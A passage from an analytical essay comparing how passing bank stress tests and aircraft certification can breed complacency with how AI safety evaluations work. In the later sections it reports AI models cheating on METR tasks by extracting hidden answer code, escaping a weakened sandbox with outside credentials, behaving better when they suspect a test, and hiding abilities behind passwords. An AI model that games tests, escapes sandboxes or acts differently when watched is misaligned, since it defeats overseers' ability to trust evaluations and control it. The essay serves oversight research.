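The formula applies only if a fail stops the activity completely, but a European bank that failed its stress test stayed open and had to repair its capital. If a fail only halves exposure, the break-even point for the better test drops from 2.5 to 1.75. Harm must also grow in proportion to exposure. This is roughly true of aircraft, since twice as many flights with the same fault should produce about twice as many crashes. But a bank's shareholders absorb the first losses, so doubling its bad loans can more than double the cost to everyone else. If harm grows with the square of exposure, the break-even point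 for the better test is about 1.6.

If the test doesn't cover a danger, its sensitivity to that danger is zero and the break-even point is 1, so any extra exposure increases the expected harm. A European bank that relied more on short-term borrowing because it had passed would therefore have increased a danger the test didn't cover, however accurately the test measured its loan losses.

The formula leaves out the benefits of exposure. People want flights and loans, and a regulator may reasonably accept some additional harm in return for them.

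### How tested banks behave

The most direct evidence on bank behaviour comes from the United States, and it is evidence against a licensing effect. *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) examined whether tested banks lent more, particularly to risky borrowers who pay high interest, or lent less, particularly to those borrowers, to reduce their own risk. The evidence supported the second hypothesis. Tested banks also charged borrowers a larger margin over their own funding costs, according to a summary of the study in Shapiro and Zeng's *Stress Testing and Bank Lending*.

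If tested banks reduce their exposure by 10%, *k* is 0.9, and even a test that catches only 20% of unsafe banks lowers expected harm by 28%. One drawback is that borrowers find it harder to get a loan.

But this research is about being tested, not about passing. A large American bank that passes can expect another test soon, so it has a reason to stay careful, whereas an aircraft manufacturer with a type certificate doesn't have to pass the same examination again the next year. The American results are therefore weak evidence about what people do after a pass that lasts.

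Supervisors may even want banks to take more risk. Shapiro and Zeng argue that a stress test also gives banks an idea of how strict future tests will be. A regulator may run a softer test to encourage lending or a tougher one to reduce risk. If banks lend more after a soft test, the policy has worked. But a softer test tends to catch fewer weak banks, so its break-even point is lower.

Theory gives more reason to worry about what banks do to pass. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) applies a model in which managers care about the bank's share price both now and later. Suppose a bank can make either patient loans, which earn 20 this year and 100 next year, or quick loans, which earn 50 and then 60. The patient loans earn more in total, 120 against 110, but investors see only this year's earnings, not which loans the bank chose. If they assume the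 loans are patient, they treat the extra 30 as a sign of high profits, still expect 100 next year, and value the bank at 150 for now. A manager who gives today's price more than a quarter of the weight will then choose the quick loans.

Investors eventually learn to expect this, but the problem remains because a bank that chooses the patient loans then looks weaker than it is. Goldstein and Sapra think bank managers could respond similarly to published stress tests, by choosing loans that help them pass but are worth less in the long run, or by selling assets at a bad price just before the test. Over time, banks might also rely on the supervisor's model and put less effort into their own. Testing would then have led them to drop a precaution, and a mistake in the shared model could affect every bank.

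Publishing results can do harm even if nobody takes more risk. In another model that Goldstein and Sapra describe, a bank suffers an extra loss if its assets fall below a value of 1. Two banks with assets worth 1.3 and 0.8 could share them and have 1.05 each, as long as neither knows which is weaker. Once a supervisor publishes the values, the stronger bank has no reason to share, and the weaker one suffers the loss. But if the average is below 1, sharing can't protect every bank, and publishing some information can help at least some of them start sharing.

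Goldstein and Sapra still favour disclosure because they think it makes the financial system as a whole more stable. They want supervisors to withhold the full model from banks and to publish each bank's exposures alongside its result, so that investors can see how the bank passed. Their paper reviews theory and some evidence from other industries, so it shows how testing could distort a bank's choices but not how often it does.

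Share prices suggest whether investors feel reassured. Candelon and Sy (2015), in *How Did Markets React to Stress Tests?*, compared the American and European tests from 2009 to 2013 and found that tests typically raised the share prices of the banks involved. The effect was large for the American test of 2009 and shrank in later years. A higher share price makes it cheaper for a bank to raise money, which could help it grow or build up capital. The price rises don't show that banks took more risk or that investors were wrong to be reassured.

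The European test of July 2011, which Dexia passed, was the only EU-wide one followed by a significant fall in share prices. It therefore probably did not make shareholders in general complacent, although the reaction to Dexia could have differed from the average. Investors may also have been judging who ran the test and how, which Candelon and Sy suggest can matter more to them than the pass mark or the amount of data published.

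### What Dexia and its governments concluded

The strongest documentary evidence that passing a test encouraged risk-taking concerns Dexia. According to the Cour des comptes, the test results made the bank, the governments and the European Commission more confident that Dexia could withstand a worsening debt crisis. Dexia told the auditors that it had been optimistic about government debt in the 2010 test and had concluded that it did not need more capital.

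Dexia had done much of the calculation itself, so the result that reassured it partly reflected its own optimism. The governments then adopted Dexia's view without commissioning a study to challenge it. The auditors hold Dexia and the governments collectively responsible.

The test is a much weaker explanation for Dexia's decision to keep its Greek, Italian and other southern European bonds. Dexia's best opportunity to reduce its Greek holdings came in the second half of 2009, well before the test results. By the time of the results in July 2010, Dexia had other reasons not to sell. Many people expected the €110bn rescue of Greece, agreed in May 2010, to end the crisis quickly. France's economy minister had asked the country's banks to help stabilise the euro area, and Dexia took part. It also still needed the bonds as collateral and wanted to avoid recording a loss.

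All but one of the German banks in the 2010 test passed, yet the Cour des comptes says that German banks did not hold on to their Greek debt. Some may have sold before the results came out, but passing evidently did not make a bank keep these bonds. The French request, which German banks did not receive, probably explains more of the difference between French and German banks.

Dexia was also reducing its risks while it passed the tests. Its holdings of southern European and Irish government bonds fell by 19% between the end of 2009 and June 2011, and it was ahead of its target for cutting short-term borrowing. Its restructuring plan barred it from paying discretionary dividends, so it could not use a pass to justify a larger payout. These facts make it unlikely that Dexia expanded because it passed, but they don't rule out a licensing effect, because it might have reduced its risks faster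 without the passes.

If Dexia had failed the 2010 stress test, its supervisor would probably have made it raise more capital. The new money might have calmed some lenders, but a few billion euros could not have covered the €46bn of collateral that its swap partners held by October 2011. Much of the new capital would probably have come from the governments and public bodies that already owned large stakes, so taxpayers could have lost even more when the bank collapsed.

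By Dexia's own account, the test contributed to a decision not to take a precaution, so this was a licensing effect. It probably contributed little to the bank's collapse.

### Why the 737 MAX kept flying

Certification exists to let aircraft fly, so the 737 MAX's flights alone do not show that anyone became careless. The months between the two crashes are more informative, because the FAA knew by then that one faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down, and it had to decide whether the aircraft could stay in service.

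Eight days after the Lion Air crash of October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser. By then it had also decided that Boeing would have to redesign MCAS. On 3 December, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA estimated that leaving MCAS as it was could lead to more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's life, killing over 2,900 people, even with the reminder. The estimate assumed 4,800 aircraft, a life of 30 years and pilots who responded correctly 99 times out of 100.

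The House committee describes this as one fatal crash every two years. But that is an average over the whole period, and fewer than 400 of the 4,800 aircraft were flying in early 2019. If every aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. With about 400 aircraft in service for seven months, the chance of another crash before then would be about 2.4%.

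The FAA was therefore accepting what its own figures implied was a small risk for a limited time, not planning to accept 15 crashes. But a one in 40 chance is still high for a crash that would probably kill everyone on board.

The real risk was probably much higher than these figures imply. About 310 aircraft were in service for the four months between the FAA's order in early November and the second crash in March, which would give only about a 1% chance of a crash in that time. If the fleet grew slowly, it would log fewer years of flying, so the same 15 crashes would imply a higher risk per aircraft, but the chance would still be only a few per cent. The FAA may have been unlucky, but it more likely overestimated how often pilots would respond correctly. If one crew in ten failed to do so, instead of one in 100, the chance of a crash before July would have been about one in five.

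The FAA had little basis for its confidence in pilots. AVweb reported that the Transportation Department's later review found the FAA lacked quantifiable data on human performance. The FAA also made its estimate before it fully understood MCAS. It began asking Boeing detailed questions about the system only at meetings in early January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*.

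The case for a licensing effect is that the FAA and Boeing kept using the reasoning behind the certification. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that its engineers had not analysed a false reading from one sensor in a key safety assessment, but had broken no rule. The FAA agreed in a draft review in February 2019. When House staff later asked Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, whether problems such as the reliance on one sensor had worried him, he said they had not, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to step in.

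Boeing took the same approach to training. In January 2019 it wrote that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual remained valid, and proposed training pilots on the redesigned system with written material only. On 1 March, nine days before the second crash, the FAA agreed to evaluate the proposal but doubted that reading would be enough.

Certification also shifted the burden of proof. Boeing had to show that the MAX met the safety rules to get it approved, but after that the FAA wanted evidence that the plane was unsafe before grounding it. Two days after the second crash, the agency said it still had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the MAX the next day, after Boeing showed officials that the two flights had followed similar paths and that a part from the wreckage indicated that the flaps were up, which was necessary for MCAS to activate.

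If the MAX had still been awaiting approval in December 2018, the FAA would probably have made Boeing fix MCAS before approving it. But the plane was already approved, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the crashes, which increased the fleet by about 60%.

There are other explanations for the decision to keep flying. Regulators often let an aircraft stay in service while the manufacturer prepares a repair, because grounding a fleet is expensive and disrupts travel. HSToday reported that the inspector general found the FAA's steps after the crashes were consistent with its usual process for assessing risk. FAA officials also blamed the first crash mostly on the pilots. In February 2019 they described it to the committee's chairman as a "one-off", although their colleagues' estimate implied that it could happen again. Bahrami later said he did not know the details of that estimate,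 and the FAA has not told the committee which senior officials had seen it.

No published document shows an official citing the certificate as the reason to keep the MAX flying. The continued use of the same assumptions and the demand for proof that the aircraft was unsafe suggest that certification encouraged risk-taking, but do not establish it.

### No sign of one in Ireland or at Target

In Ireland, no known document shows that anyone dropped a precaution because of the July 2010 stress test results. The authorities did not lower the capital levels set in March, and in September the central bank demanded more capital from AIB.

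Failing the test might have changed little at AIB, which already had a plan to repair its capital. But a fail could have made lenders withdraw sooner or led supervisors to order an outside review of the loans before the following spring. There is no evidence, however, that supervisors considered such a review in July and rejected it because the banks had passed.

Nothing published about Target shows that it cancelled or postponed a security measure because of its certificate. Staff in its security centre ignored alerts about the theft, but there is no sign that the certificate influenced them. Security staff had also reportedly raised concerns about the cash registers. A manager's reply that the company had just passed its audit would be good evidence of a licensing effect, but no such reply is public. Target's executive mentioned the certificate to the Senate after the theft, when he was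 defending the company.

The hotel group Marriott is a more likely example. Its auditors wrongly reported that certain systems required a second proof of identity, and a company that believes a precaution is already in place has little reason to add it. This too only suggests a licensing effect, because nobody has shown that Marriott would have checked for itself if the auditors had said nothing. But a specific error like this is more likely than a general certificate to lead a company to omit a precaution, because the company thinks it knows exactly which check it can skip.

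## Which of these failures can recur in AI safety evaluations?

Before releasing a new model, AI developers test whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. They call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. The results influence whether the developer releases the model, who may use it and which safeguards it gets.

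### What one system card allowed

The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), published by the American developer Anthropic, is a typical example. Anthropic sets thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy and judges each new model against them. Two of these thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons.

| Danger | Threshold | Finding for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
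| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background | Treated as reached |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | The model could do the work of rare experts | Not reached |
| Automated AI research | AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of AI development | Not reached |

Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 after it reached CB-1, with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous ones. Only the two findings that the model had not reached a threshold resemble a pass, because they allowed Anthropic to release it without stronger measures.

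Some poor results had no threshold. Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves when it acts on a user's behalf without the extra safeguards it has in normal use, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The safeguards may make up for this, but readers have to take that partly on trust.

The finding on CB-2 relied on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. But Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty" in that model's *System Card* (2026), published three weeks earlier. Judging a model by how it differs from the last one saves work, as it did when Boeing amended the 737's certificate, but any mistake in the first judgement carries over. Small improvements also compound. If each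 model is 10% more capable than the one before, the fifth new model is 61% more capable than the original.

Anthropic still worked this way in November, when it released Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi likes the clarity of listing only what has changed, but he fears that Anthropic will keep repeating an old argument after it has stopped being credible.

### What the testers fail to bring out

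Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do, for instance by giving it clear instructions, suitable tools and enough time. Weak elicitation creates a coverage gap, because the test misses capabilities that a determined user could bring out.

In one biology test of Mythos 5.2, teams of experts used the model to work on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But according to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, the teams had significant operational problems, some caused by the software around the model. The low scores may be partly due to that software. Someone planning an attack could fix such problems and would probably have far longer than the 16 hours the teams seem to have had.

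The scores are still some evidence that the model falls short of CB-2, and thezvi agrees that it does. He objects that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have changed its mind. Without such a figure, the company can interpret each modest improvement as too small to matter.

Testers can avoid one obvious gap by using a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic used one to test whether Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign. Testers can also train the model further on the dangerous task. Greenblatt, Roger, Krasheninnikov and Krueger tried this approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They hid abilities in models so that they appeared only when a prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples was often enough to bring the abilities back without the password. This is encouraging, but an ability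 hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than one nobody knows to look for.

Many tests also consist of a single question. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that such tests may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. For example, a model may refuse a direct request but give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

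### Developers as their own examiners

Kumari reports that most safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. Their employees face much the same conflict of interest as the Boeing staff who certified the 737 MAX for the FAA. In the United States, no regulator has to approve an AI model before its release.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover all its models together. In February 2026 it concluded that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

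The next dispute was over whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR thought these models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. From benchmark scores, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

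Four days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said that using the model internally did not double its rate of progress. It estimated the acceleration at 1.88, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28. When it repeated the calculation 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Thezvi objects that nobody can confidently rule out a doubling from these figures. In Anthropic's favour, the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI, and METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI.

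The day after the release, according to thezvi, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its planned share sale to say that it had met the threshold after all. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The system card and the prospectus can both be right, because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. But someone who read only the system card would have thought Anthropic was still below the threshold.

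Anthropic also writes the thresholds. The CB-2 threshold used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people trying to make novel weapons, and now covers one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. There is a reasonable case for the change, because "significantly help" is vague and might apply to a good search engine. But some models now below the threshold might have been above it under the old wording.

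### One test, three results

METR (2026) measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got very different results depending on how it scored cheating. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On some tasks GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer.

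| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers exclude those four tasks. The choice of how to count cheating had a larger effect in METR's test because the model cheated on several of the longest tasks, which influence the estimate most.

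Each method can be defended, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have done it honestly if cheating had been impossible. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, so its own measurement did little to support its conclusion that the model fell short of OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

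Dexia's capital ratio also depended heavily on how it was calculated, at 12.1% with risk weights and 3.1% without. METR published all three of its figures and explained the choice, but investors had to work out Dexia's lower ratio themselves.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently if something in its instructions or surroundings suggests that it is being tested, whereas a bank's loans do not become safer when a supervisor examines them.

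Apollo Research, a British evaluator, and OpenAI found evidence that AI models can behave better when they think they are being tested, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of this, and more common when they made them less aware. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

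Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes for a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 2.9% of them. If it suspects a test in 5% of real situations, it will misbehave in about 19% of them. Running the test more often would only make the 2.9% estimate more precise.

Some recent improvements are hard to interpret because the model may have suspected it was being tested. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. A model could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).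 Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

Test recognition is unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Opus 5.5 expressed suspicion less often, but its rate in the same scenarios was almost as low, at 3.3%. This comparison is imperfect because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

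A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In one incident in 2026, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest incident of this kind happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents occurred in test environments run by outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and the company has since asked such testers to follow a set of safety practices.

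If a model can recognise tests, even a good result can be worrying. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't show whether they have, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

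### When the safeguards are off

Developers can change a model, its tools or its safeguards within days. Anthropic releases the same model as Fable, with strict safeguards, and as Mythos, with looser ones for approved users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A safety finding for Fable therefore depends on its safeguards as well as on the model.

Anthropic discovered in 2026 that its biological filters had been off for about 50,000 contractors who chatted with its models and rated the answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, The Next Web reports, and the contractors had around 133 million exchanges with the models between May 2025 and April 2026. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, but many of these companies could not have screened out someone looking for help with a weapon.

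The harm was probably small. Anthropic had another model search every message the contractors had sent, and staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that did not come from deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company's February 2026 risk report had not covered these platforms. In August Anthropic corrected its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

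Target's auditor made a similar mistake, since it most likely assumed that a barrier protected the payment network it was judging. In both cases, someone had to check where the protection stopped, because a better test of the protected part would not have helped.

A change after testing can also reduce the risk. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released, so METR's result was more likely to overstate than understate the released version's ability. The stronger version remained inside the company, however.

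### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers often add safeguards when they cannot rule out a danger, whereas the regulator left the 737 MAX in service even though it could not rule out a fault in MCAS. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. It says the evidence for newer models is "no longer certain", so it has restricted a wide range of biological questions, WDBO reported. In this case an uncertain result led to more caution, the opposite of a licensing effect.

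But this makes the company more dependent on its tests of the safeguards. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning an especially dangerous way of getting past the filters. That result has the same weakness as any clean penetration test, because users have far more time to look for a way in than the testers had.

Some evaluations do stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI acted on the bad result even though it ran the tests itself and had already planned the release. But it was also under heavy public pressure after its models had broken into outside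 systems that summer, so this case may not show what a developer would do without such pressure.

AI evaluation also lacks aviation's long accident record. Airlines fly the same design for decades, and investigators publish what they learn from each crash. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after ten weeks, which is too short a time to learn much about rare failures. Misuse may leave no trace. A record is beginning to form, partly through the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November and alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

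One advantage AI testers have over Boeing's is that they can easily run a model through thousands of situations. Boeing used a few simulator sessions to judge how pilots would respond to a runaway stabiliser. Running more tests helps AI testers find rare behaviour, as long as the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

### Who draws the comparison, and who rejects it

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho (2022) compared AI testing with audits in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable, and that much depends on how the system involves outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that critics liken letting AI companies write the rules to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

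In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor reject an assumption behind such comparisons, that testing a model alone can establish its safety. They argue that whether a model's output is dangerous depends mostly on who uses it and for what. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster. On this view, defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

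This objection is strong for everyday abilities like writing emails. It is weaker for abilities with few harmless uses, and for models that break into other systems while working on a task. Anthropic's two versions of the same model partly support Narayanan and Kapoor, since the company treats the users and the filters as part of what makes a release safe. But this is a reason to test the model together with its users and filters, and testing the model on its own is still useful.

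### Bringing in outsiders

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for each company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI announced agreements with four such organisations in November. Anthropic had already given METR, an outside evaluator, access to internal data for an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

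| | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider sees | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | What it needs to assess the company's controls, monitoring and detection systems | A committee of the company's board should ensure that it fixes the problem |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | Selected models, code, data and monitoring systems, and some employees | Published reports |
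| METR's study of Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal data, unreleased models' scores and interviews with staff | A published report, parts of which Anthropic could remove |

The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that dislikes an auditor's approach can therefore choose another, as merchants can with their payment card assessors. Its board then decides what to do about the findings.

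It is also unclear who will pay for AI safety evaluations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat which suggests that who pays matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

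The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Random assignment would be difficult in AI because few organisations have the necessary skills. But AI companies could pay into a common fund now, and someone could recheck a sample of evaluations.

The evaluators' access is also disputed. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Under the November agreements, they can see some of the company's models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research, one of the four, must involve OpenAI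 before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Boeing's representatives knew about the slow pilot response but had few ways to tell the FAA, so limits on informal contact with assessors are a weakness. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Whoever is right, other employees may become more reluctant to speak to assessors.

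Developers also control part of what evaluators publish. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For its study of Anthropic, METR won the right to say when the company had removed something. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

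Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a better reason for secrecy than the card networks had for concealing which assessor had cleared which merchant. But a regulator or a second evaluator could still check the evidence in confidence.

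Laws could require outside audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and a report on each new frontier model, but not to hire an auditor. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing it to affect AI governance elsewhere. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for outside auditors. But large merchants must have payment card audits too, and they still choose the assessor. A law that requires audits therefore also needs rules about who appoints the auditor and what happens after a bad report.

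### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to explain why its test scores justify a release, not just report them. Engineers have long used safety cases for hazardous systems, and Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue, for example, that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that its safeguards would prevent one.

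In its part on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument into eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a critic refutes one claim, readers can see which parts of the conclusion depend on it.

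The developer still writes the argument, so someone else has to review it. For its August report, Anthropic used one of its own models, Mythos 5, alongside human reviewers. The model's assessment took 24 minutes and included the criticism that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair and published the report anyway, according to The Next Web. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so by August.

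The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, prepared between 2001 and 2005, missed a fire risk. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) blamed the safety case's failure partly on a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. An AI developer whose earlier models have caused no catastrophe could make the same assumption about a new one. That would be harder if the developer had to state, before testing, which results would show that the model was too dangerous to release.
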